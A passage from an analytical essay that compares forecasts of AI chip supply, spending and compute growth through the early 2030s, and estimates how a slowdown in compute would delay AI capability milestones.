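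H100 prices fell by more than half between summer 2023 and early 2025, and they could fall again if AI spending drops. Still, six to eight years seems a better estimate of a chip's whole working life than three. On that estimate, if growth in chip output fell in 2028, growth in the total stock of chips would fully slow between 2034 and 2036, a few years later than Nesov expects.

### Why the largest training run can follow a different path

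Developers usually train their largest models on fairly new chips. For five chip designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A chip bought a year after release would have had a year less of use in training frontier models.

Growth in the largest run's compute could therefore slow before growth in the total stock does. Suppose a developer uses only chips made in the past two years. In the example with 1.3-fold growth after 2028, the supply of such chips grows 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.3-fold a year from 2030. Growth in the total stock does not slow to that rate until 2033.

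While output grows quickly, old chips provide a small share of total computing power because new ones soon far outnumber them. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere, the A100's generation, provided 87% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in late 2022 but only 21% two years later, even though Ampere's total had risen slightly. Slower growth would raise old chips' share. In the example, chips more than two years old provide 15% of the stock's computing power in 2028 and 44% in 2033. Developers could keep these chips for inference and experiments.

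The chips are also spread over many sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock has grown since 2022. Colossus 2, the largest known site, holds at most about 7% of the stock. A developer could therefore increase its largest training run for some time by building bigger sites, even if the stock grew more slowly. It could also link several sites, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower connections.

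The delay between sale and operation postpones the effect of a slowdown by another three to six months and leaves a backlog of chips waiting for installation. With a six-month delay, 63% of the computing power sold so far is running if the total sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and 88% is running if it grows 1.3-fold. As sales growth slows, the running stock therefore grows faster than the sold stock for a while. Training and releasing a model take several more months, so a slowdown in chip sales might not show up in new models for about a year.

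Larger data centre projects may also take longer to build. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed for the next expansion. On that assumption, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI notes that this slowdown applies mainly to total compute, and that the developer's largest training runs could still grow 5-fold a year. For that to happen, the developer would have to give a rising share of its chips to each run.

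## Forecasts of the slowdown compared

Most forecasters expect AI computing power to grow much more slowly in the early 2030s than it does now, but they disagree about why. Some think AI companies will run out of money to spend on chips. Others think factories can't expand fast enough, or that larger projects will take longer to finish. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that factories are the limit, although investors had become more cautious by November. Multiplying the separate sources of growth suggests that the computing power of new AI chips will grow about 1.2- to 1.7-fold a year in the early 2030s, compared with 2.5-fold recently.

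### The main projections

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to the end of the decade. Dean wrote the April 2025 *Compute Forecast* for the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's future with AI, includes its own forecast, which draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work.

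In November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports the new totals, and *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026), from the newsletter 456X Semi-AI, adds yearly figures.

| Forecast | What it measures | Main limit | When growth slows | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
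|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run | Power, then chips | Not before 2030 | 4-fold | No forecast |
| Dean, April 2025 | Silicon made into AI chips | Wafers | After 2027 | 1.65-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Nesov, 2025 | Largest training system | Money | 2028–2029 | 3.55-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Nesov and a commenter, 2025 | Largest training system | Money and factories | 2028 | 3.5-fold | 1.55-fold |
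| Epoch AI, September 2025 | One developer's compute, in dollars | Length of projects | Gradually from 2025 | 2.2-fold | About 1.5-fold on average to 2035 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Largest training run | None it considers decisive | Not before 2030 | 4- to 5-fold | No forecast |
| Nesov, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, 2026 | World chip output and stock | EUV machines and skilled workers | 2028 for output, 2032 for stock | No figure | No figure |
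| Europe 2031, 2026 | World AI compute, in gigawatts | EUV machines | Already slowing | 3.4-fold, now 2.2-fold | 1.25-fold by 2031 |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2026, in 456X Semi-AI | Spending on AI accelerators | Money | 2028 | 1.6-fold in 2027 | 1.05- to 1.21-fold in 2028–2030 |

The rates are not directly comparable because they measure different things. A gigawatt of new chips does more computing than a gigawatt of old ones. Epoch AI found that speed per watt improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean 1.6-fold growth in computing power.

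Europe 2031 gives a historical growth rate of 3.4-fold, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for computing power, but it states its forecast in gigawatts. Part of the slowdown it describes may therefore come from the change of unit.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study against the record

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would produce a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

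| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because each step has to finish before the next one starts. Extra chips can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount, adding more data barely improves the model.

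Epoch AI started its chip estimate with 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and assumed that output would grow by 5 to 20% a year. Factories would then make 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030, about 20% of them for data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory supply to allow GPU production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. It assumed that one developer would get 10 to 40% of the chips, use about 80% of those for training, and train for two to nine months. The median result was the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

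The target run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs fewer chips. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 20 million H100s would complete it in a little under five months. If the developer had a fifth of the world's chips, the world total would have to be 100 million.

The next table compares the study's main assumptions with what has happened since.

| Assumption in 2024 | Record so far |
|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging capacity grows 1.3- to 2-fold a year | About 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
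| HBM grows 1.45- to 1.6-fold a year after 2024 | The four largest designers spent about 2.7 times as much on HBM in 2025 as in 2024 |
| Leading-edge output starts at 1.2 to 4 million wafers a year | About 3.8 million wafers at 5 nm and 3 nm in 2025 |
| About 20% of leading-edge wafers go to data-centre GPUs | About 12% in 2025, perhaps 30% in 2026 with CPUs and networking chips |

Epoch AI underestimated how fast packaging capacity would grow. TSMC had planned to expand capacity by 60% a year, which would have given about 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, roughly half of what it achieved. The comparison for HBM is weaker because it uses spending, which also reflects prices and newer products, but Dean cites reports that HBM production lines grew 2.5-fold in 2024 alone.

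The wafer estimate was more accurate, but AI's share of wafers rose faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI had considered that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's newest process, as Apple did in 2023 with about 90% of 3 nm output, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI chips made up more than half of that process's output.

If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. There could therefore be enough chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP well before 2030. But AI companies have built up this stock partly by taking wafers from other products sooner than Epoch AI expected, which leaves fewer wafers to take in the 2030s.

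### Trends extended to 2030 and beyond

*AI in 2030* gives a similar figure for the end of the decade, about 10²⁹ FLOP, or 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI expected the cost of a frontier model to rise two- to threefold a year and the hardware needed to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. It thought developers could afford this if their revenue kept tripling each year. It considered a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

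The report also forecasts that the world's installed computing capacity will grow only 2.3-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than that, according to the report, because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs did not get longer, five years of fourfold annual growth in training compute would raise that share to 40%. Growth of 4.5-fold a year would raise it to 72%, and fivefold growth would raise it above 100%. The training forecast is therefore plausible only near the bottom of its range, unless installed capacity grows faster than 2.3-fold a year, as it has so far.

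In its 2026 estimate of inference capacity, Epoch AI extended growth in world computing power of 3.4-fold a year to 2032, a 1,500-fold increase over six years. Europe 2031 gives a figure of about 30 gigawatts for the beginning of 2026. From that base, and allowing for more efficient chips, the increase would require roughly 10,000 gigawatts of electricity, nearly nine times the generating capacity of the United States. Epoch AI was not testing whether factories and power stations could keep up, but the result shows that the present rate is a poor forecast for the 2030s.

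Forecasts that begin with demand can have the same weakness. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of AI video, includes a scenario in which video generation grows 60-fold from 2026 to 2030 and the number of GPUs grows with it. The study acknowledges that its model leaves out supply limits and that such growth would depend on new factories that take years to build.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that compute can keep growing at current rates until around 2030 and says experts disagree about what happens after that. It traces the disagreement to energy and high-quality data. The shortages of 2026 suggest that the supply of memory and EUV machines matters too.

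### The argument from longer projects

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in training compute would slow even if investors remained willing to pay and suppliers could eventually deliver. It measured lead time, the delay between planning an AI model and releasing it, and found that larger investments require slower kinds of construction.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
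|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment, or by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion. Epoch AI assumed that investors expand in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before paying for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On these assumptions, longer lead times would delay the company's first trillion dollars' worth of compute by five years, to about 2035.

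The five-year delay is longer than one would expect from the lead times because each wait delays every later stage. If OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at each stage, which is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, each stage takes about four months longer than the one before. The first five stages then run late by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, a total of five years. By the last stage, compute measured in dollars is growing only about 1.3-fold a year.

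The result depends heavily on the delay per tenfold increase. Another passage in the same essay puts it at eight months, with four as a plausible alternative. In the example above, eight months would cut the total delay to about three and a half years, and four months would cut it to less than two.

Companies can also shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding or open a large site one building at a time. Epoch AI thought such measures would soften the slowdown but not prevent it.

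So far, OpenAI has not slowed down. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Developers have also signed multiyear contracts, such as Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, without waiting for the previous stage to pay off. This weakens the argument's main assumption. But if AI revenue disappoints and lenders go back to funding one stage at a time, the long lead times will matter again.

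### When spending stops rising

Nesov's 2025 forecast begins with the cost of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, with a combined speed of 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, totaling about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is about a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

Much of the increase came from higher spending. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected Abilene's computing equipment to cost $22 to $28 billion. If costs kept rising at the same rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

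If spending levelled off, the compute of leading systems would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Between 2022 and 2028, the compute of leading systems would have grown 3.55-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in total. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

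A commenter replied that chip production might grow 1.3-fold a year once AI had used up the spare factory capacity, and that computing power per unit of silicon might grow 1.2-fold a year. Together, these would increase total computing power about 1.55-fold a year.

Nesov then reached almost the same rate by assuming that spending grows slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI companies of 2050 could each invest three times $140 billion a year, and put two years' investment into one system, it would cost $840 billion. Investment would grow about 1.1-fold a year, and 1.1 × 1.4 also gives a rate of about 1.55-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

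Nesov thought a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 could bankrupt many AI companies, and that investment would then recover from a lower level.

The ceiling on spending already looks too low. Nesov suggested that one company might build five gigawatts of data centres every two years if AI did not improve much. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and if its forecast for 2027 means about 12, it will add about ten in two years. Nesov also suggested that a winning AI company might earn around $100 billion a year without much better models, because the largest technology companies earn roughly that much from products that everyone uses. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026. These figures make it less certain than it looked in 2025 that money will limit growth in 2028, but companies still have to pay for the larger commitments they have made since.

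Other forecasters have predicted a slowdown in spending too early. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia forecast that sales of AI data-centre chips would reach $207 billion that year and $286 billion in 2030. SemiAnalysis has since estimated that buyers will spend $392 billion in 2026, more than Omdia forecast for 2030. S&P Global (2026) expects infrastructure revenue to grow 21% a year for training and 39% a year for inference until 2030. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, that forecast implies that training compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, far below its historical rate.

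### From money to machines

A year later, Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* named EUV machines and skilled workers, rather than money, as the limit. It also gave a different reason for growth to speed up again, which was that robots would build factories and more robots. Nesov expects AI to make robots broadly useful between 2030 and 2034, and industry to then spend three to five years converting to robot production. If this industry doubled every year, the world's capacity to make compute would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years, by 2044 to 2050. The date is close to the one in the 2025 forecast, but growth would be slow at first and then very fast. One commenter expected companies to mass-produce robots before they became profitable, as companies did with AI data centres, which would bring the later dates forward.

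Dean had already identified wafers as the limit after 2027, in a forecast that has held up fairly well. Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. Dean also estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2023. A share of 12% two years later means that the share doubled each year. Dean expected growth in AI silicon production to slow from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold once AI could no longer draw on spare wafers. With chip efficiency improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power of the chips made each year would still grow about 1.7-fold annually.

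Europe 2031 forecasts somewhat slower growth than the AI Futures Project did in 2025. It now forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, and gives the group's older forecast as 435 gigawatts in 2030. It describes the slower growth as in line with the group's forthcoming work, which an earlier draft describes as part of a new scenario called *AI 2030*.

It checks this figure against Patel's estimate for EUV machines and calculates that the machines could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips. Going from 30 to 370 gigawatts would take about 40% of that capacity, not counting replacements for old chips. Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use only about 30% in 2030. If AI's share were 30% throughout, the machines would make AI chips for 230 to 260 gigawatts. Europe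 2031's forecast therefore requires AI to keep taking a growing share of EUV capacity until the end of the decade.

Enverus expects annual production of AI chips to reach 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. That seems too low even on Enverus's own assumptions. With 700 EUV machines, and 3.5 machines needed per gigawatt of annual production, 30% of EUV capacity would make about 60 gigawatts of chips a year. Enverus may be counting only the power that the chips draw, and not the rest of the data center, but this probably does not explain the whole difference.

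### Telling the three limits apart

A lack of money, slow factories and long projects would all reduce the compute that developers have, but they would affect suppliers differently.

| Evidence | If money is the limit | If factories are the limit | If projects take too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of memory and wafers | Fall | Rise | Level off or fall as chips pile up |
| Suppliers' profit margins | Shrink | Widen | Change little at first |
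| Unused capacity | Idle fabs and tools | Very little | Finished chips waiting for buildings |
| Rents for working AI chips | Fall | Rise | Rise |

Prices alone can mislead because they fall both when buyers run out of money and when new factories open. Suppliers sell fewer chips than they had planned in the first case and more in the second, so telling the two apart requires looking at both prices and quantities.

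For most of 2026, revenue and prices suggested that factory capacity was limiting chip supply. theCUBE Research cites an industry forecast that global chip revenue will rise from about $800 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026. Factory capacity was growing by only about 7% a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and more expensive products. Digital Today reports that contract prices for LPDDR5, the memory used in phones, had more than tripled since early 2025, and that SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by as much as 20% by year-end.

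Profit margins, supply bottlenecks and rental prices also suggest that the chip industry's customers have not run out of money. 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a Chinese account of a conference in October 2026, puts memory makers' gross margins at 88 to 90%. At the conference, Patel said substrates, the boards that carry packaged chips, were one of the most serious bottlenecks because Japanese suppliers were expanding cautiously. TSMC was running its 3 nm lines beyond their rated capacity, and rental prices for old H100s had risen since the previous autumn.

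But financing was already becoming harder. 李 reports that some smaller cloud companies had to pay almost 15% interest on unsecured bonds. Patel said that companies other than the largest cloud providers accounted for nearly half of all construction, and that few of them could borrow unless a large provider promised to use the data centre. The cost of a one-gigawatt data centre had also risen from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion. A shortage of parts can therefore leave companies short of money, because each budget buys fewer chips.

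The clearest sign of a limit on funding came in November. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030, mainly because AI developers' revenue was growing more slowly and investors had become cautious. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, an example of projects taking longer, mattered less. The table below gives the revised forecast from 456X Semi-AI, with the 2028 and 2030 totals from EconoTimes.

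| Year | Spending on AI accelerators | Growth in spending | Growth in silicon area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | | |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | 80% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | 57% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | |

Spending almost stops growing in 2029, but the silicon area of the accelerators grows by more than half. The price per square millimetre would have to fall by about a third in both 2028 and 2029. SemiAnalysis expects cheaper HBM, lower margins at Nvidia and more competition from chips that Google and Amazon design. If computing power per wafer also rose by 20% a year, the computing power of new chips would still roughly double in 2028 and again in 2029, so growth in compute can slow much less than growth in spending.

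SemiAnalysis lowered its 2030 forecasts for silicon area by 15% and for spending by 40%, so the expected price per unit of area fell by about 29%. The combination of lower prices and lower quantities points to weaker demand, which agrees with the reasons SemiAnalysis gave. Even after this cut, growth in silicon would put pressure on factories, because silicon area grows 2.8-fold over 2028 and 2029, while on Patel's figures the number of EUV machines grows only 1.4-fold. Unless the machines become much faster, AI's share of them would have to roughly double in those two years.

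Rents for AI chips had also begun to fall in places. 马 (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*, reports that SpaceX had cut rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35%, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on some H200s. The article also says SemiAnalysis thinks new American export restrictions and more custom chips could leave the United States with a surplus. Rent cuts at one company are weak evidence, and a surplus caused by export rules would be little evidence of how many chips the world's factories can make.

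The main limit may therefore change before 2030. Factory capacity limits growth in 2026 and will probably do so through most of 2027. In 2028 and 2029, money could become the tighter limit, just as new factories open and prices fall. If AI revenue then grows enough to restore investors' confidence, the number of EUV machines would again become the main limit in the early 2030s. If revenue does not grow enough, chipmakers will have idle capacity and order fewer machines, which would slow growth for years afterwards.

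### Low, middle and high growth for the early 2030s

Three scenarios for 2031 to 2035 combine these factors. In all three, buyers can afford every chip that factories make, memory and packaging supply keeps pace with processor supply, and neither robots nor AI speeds up factory construction.

- **Wafers.** In the low case, ASML's shipments level off at 100 EUV machines a year, while more complicated wafers and occasional retirements offset any gain in speed. In the middle case, shipments level off at 110, and faster machines add a net 5% a year. In the high case, shipments grow 30% a year until 2030 and 10% a year after that, with the same gain in speed.
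- **AI's share of wafers.** AI can take at most 70%, which leaves some for phones, PCs and other products. It already has 70% in 2030 in the low case. It rises to 70% by 2035 from 60% in the middle case and from 50% in the high case.
- **Computing power per wafer.** In the low case, only denser and faster transistors contribute, at about 10% a year. Better chip designs raise this to 20% in the middle case. The high case, at 30%, is a little below the rate from the A100 to Rubin.

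| Yearly growth, 2031–2035 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| AI's share of wafers | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **Computing power of new AI chips** | **1.21** | **1.45** | **1.74** |
| Installed stock, average | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Largest run's share of the stock | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| **Largest training run** | **1.4** | **1.8** | **2.3** |

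In the low and middle cases, the stock grows faster than output because output grew faster in earlier years and the stock's growth rate takes time to fall. By 2035 the stock is growing about 1.3-fold a year in the low case and 1.5-fold in the middle case. These figures assume that output grows 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and 1.8-fold a year from 2028 to 2030, and that chips last seven years.

The least certain assumption is the share of the world's compute that the largest training run uses. From 2030 to 2035, this share stays level in the low case, doubles in the middle case and quadruples in the high case, while the length of runs stays the same in all three. The compute used in the largest run grows 5-fold, 18-fold and almost 70-fold respectively over those five years, compared with about 1,000-fold at the old rate of fourfold a year.

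The three factors behind chip output could all turn out low together. If AI investment collapsed, chipmakers would order fewer EUV machines, research budgets would shrink, and phone makers could buy some of the wafers that would otherwise go to AI chips. A boom would raise all three factors, although wafer output and chip designs would still take years to improve.

If the price of the chips from each wafer stayed the same, spending on accelerators would have to grow as fast as the number of wafers that AI uses. Starting from SemiAnalysis's forecast of $923 billion in 2030, spending would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2035 in the low case, $2.3 trillion in the middle case and $4 trillion in the high case. The high case would take about 3.5% of today's gross world product, excluding buildings and power. It therefore needs far more revenue from AI as well as faster factories, while the middle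 case might need little more than $923 billion a year if chip prices kept falling.

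## What slower compute growth would mean for AI capability

If compute growth slowed, AI progress would probably slow too, but not by as much. If compute for the largest training runs grew 1.8-fold a year in the early 2030s instead of fourfold, capability might advance at 40 to 70% of its former pace, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. In 2026, progress in capability sped up while compute growth did not, which gives some support to the upper part of that range.

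### A threshold at an unknown distance

Suppose that an important capability, such as doing an AI researcher's whole job, appears once a training run is large enough, but nobody knows how large. A forecaster might treat every doubling of compute as equally likely to be the one that crosses the threshold. The chance of crossing it in a given year then depends on how many doublings happen that year:

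yearly chance = chance per doubling × log₂(yearly growth)

Training compute doubles twice a year if it grows fourfold annually, and 0.85 times a year if it grows 1.8-fold. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase, about ten doublings, takes at the growth rates in the previous section.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Doublings a year | Years for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
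| 4 | Historical trend for the largest runs | 2.0 | 5 |
| 3.55 | Nesov's 2025 forecast, before the slowdown | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 2.3 | High case for 2031–2035 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 1.8 | Middle case | 0.85 | 12 |
| 1.55 | Nesov and a commenter, after the slowdown | 0.6 | 16 |
| 1.4 | Nesov's 2025 forecast, after the slowdown, and the low case | 0.5 | 21 |

If compute grows fast before the slowdown, much of the chance of crossing the threshold therefore falls in those few years. Suppose the threshold is certain to lie within the next millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, and is equally likely to fall in each one. If compute grows fourfold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it doubles eight times, which gives a 40% chance of crossing the threshold by then. The remaining 12 doublings, which hold the other 60%, would take six more years at the old rate but 14 years at 1.8-fold annual growth.

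| Chance that AI has crossed the threshold | Growth stays fourfold | Growth slows to 1.8-fold after 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | None |
| 50% | End of 2031 | Early 2033 | 1.3 years |
| 75% | Mid-2034 | Early 2039 | 4.7 years |
| 90% | End of 2035 | Late 2042 | 6.7 years |

The slowdown barely changes the median date for reaching the threshold, but it delays the later dates by years. Chip supply is therefore a good reason to revise a forecast only if the forecaster thinks the threshold is far away.

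The even spread over doublings is a convenient assumption, and a forecaster should also revise their view of the remaining doublings after each one that passes without success. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the threshold as fixed, although better training methods lower it every year.

### Adding better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. Forecasters multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold.

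If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year after training compute growth slowed to 1.8-fold, effective compute would still grow 6.3-fold a year, which is 70% of the old pace on the logarithmic scale used above. But algorithmic progress may also slow when compute growth does. One forum writer guesses that about half of this progress depends on growing compute, while a commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* puts the figure above 90%. The next table applies these estimates to the same slowdown.

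| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Algorithmic gain a year after the slowdown | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 70% |
| Half | 2.4-fold | 4.4-fold | 56% |
| 90% | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 45% |
| All | 1.7-fold | 3.1-fold | 42% |

The dispute matters more if compute stops growing. The writer who guesses one half also thinks that about half of all AI progress comes directly from compute. Stopping compute growth would then remove that half and half of the rest, leaving about a quarter of the former pace. Under the higher estimate, 90% of the rest would also be lost, leaving about a twentieth.

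### Why algorithms might depend on compute

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so slower growth means fewer or smaller experiments. Epoch AI expects this to make new algorithms harder to find. Some algorithms also save more compute in larger training runs, so they keep raising efficiency as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this second effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the methods Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and published estimates for other methods brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

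The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the easier of two targets for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one, which took a larger run. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023 gave a factor of about 350.

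A better balance between model size and amount of training data also saves more compute in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including those from semiconductor supply, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The extrapolation is very long, because the largest test models had 29 million parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from its own successful attempts) became a major part of training.

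The 88% also depends on the choice of baseline. As training runs grow, a modern Transformer's efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over another Transformer of standard design stays at about twofold.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this effect is probably small in the figures AI companies use, because the companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year before. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

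In this example, about a quarter of the measured progress comes from the larger run, again on a logarithmic scale. The comparison with LSTMs gives a much higher share because it covers the enormous increase in compute since the Transformer was invented. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a single year, though only the companies have the data to check.

An experiment at fixed compute also found considerable progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. (Patel here is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

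Large models may benefit less from carefully chosen data than these small ones did. Patel and Han also think that research on model design was valuable mainly because it let training runs grow without becoming unstable or running out of memory. If runs stopped growing, such research would be worth less.

### The AI Futures Project's model

A developer of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model used it to test what would happen if compute for both training and experiments stopped growing. The table shows when AI could take over the coding in AI research, and how much longer it could then take to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

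| Compute growth | AI takes over the coding | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues, but more slowly | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

In the model, if compute growth stopped in 2027, the first step would take 12 years instead of three. A stop in 2029 would delay it by only about a year, because companies would already have many more chips and AI would be closer to completing the step. A supply limit that takes effect after 2030 might therefore come too late to delay this step much, if the model's default date for it is roughly right.

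The developer also estimated how much of the growth in research effort comes from compute, assuming that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort 2.5-fold. This compute now grows about threefold a year, which raises effort about 1.55-fold. Human labour is doubling each year but raises effort only about 1.2-fold, partly because more programmers cannot make up for too few experiments. Allowing for slower growth in both later this decade, the developer estimates that compute provides about 70% of the growth in research effort.

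If experiment compute stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would gradually fall towards 30% of what it would otherwise have been. The slowdown would take years because researchers would lose only the additional experiments that more compute would have allowed.

The model's default forecast already includes a slowdown in the growth of experiment compute, from threefold to about twofold a year by 2030, so adding a further delay for that slowdown would count it twice. The 70% figure also depends on surveys and interviews, since nobody has run an experiment in which a leading AI company's compute stopped growing.

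*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a policy proposal from the same group, estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the paper's example, a company had been using 64% of its compute for this research, so the limit cuts its research compute about fourfold. If the company's total compute grows threefold a year, its research compute returns to the earlier level in about 16 months. Unlike this one-time cut, slower compute growth causes a delay that keeps getting longer.

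### Linking compute to the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) related compute to time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

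The argument has three steps:

- **From effective compute to time horizon.** Ten times as much effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, which corresponds to a power of 0.454.
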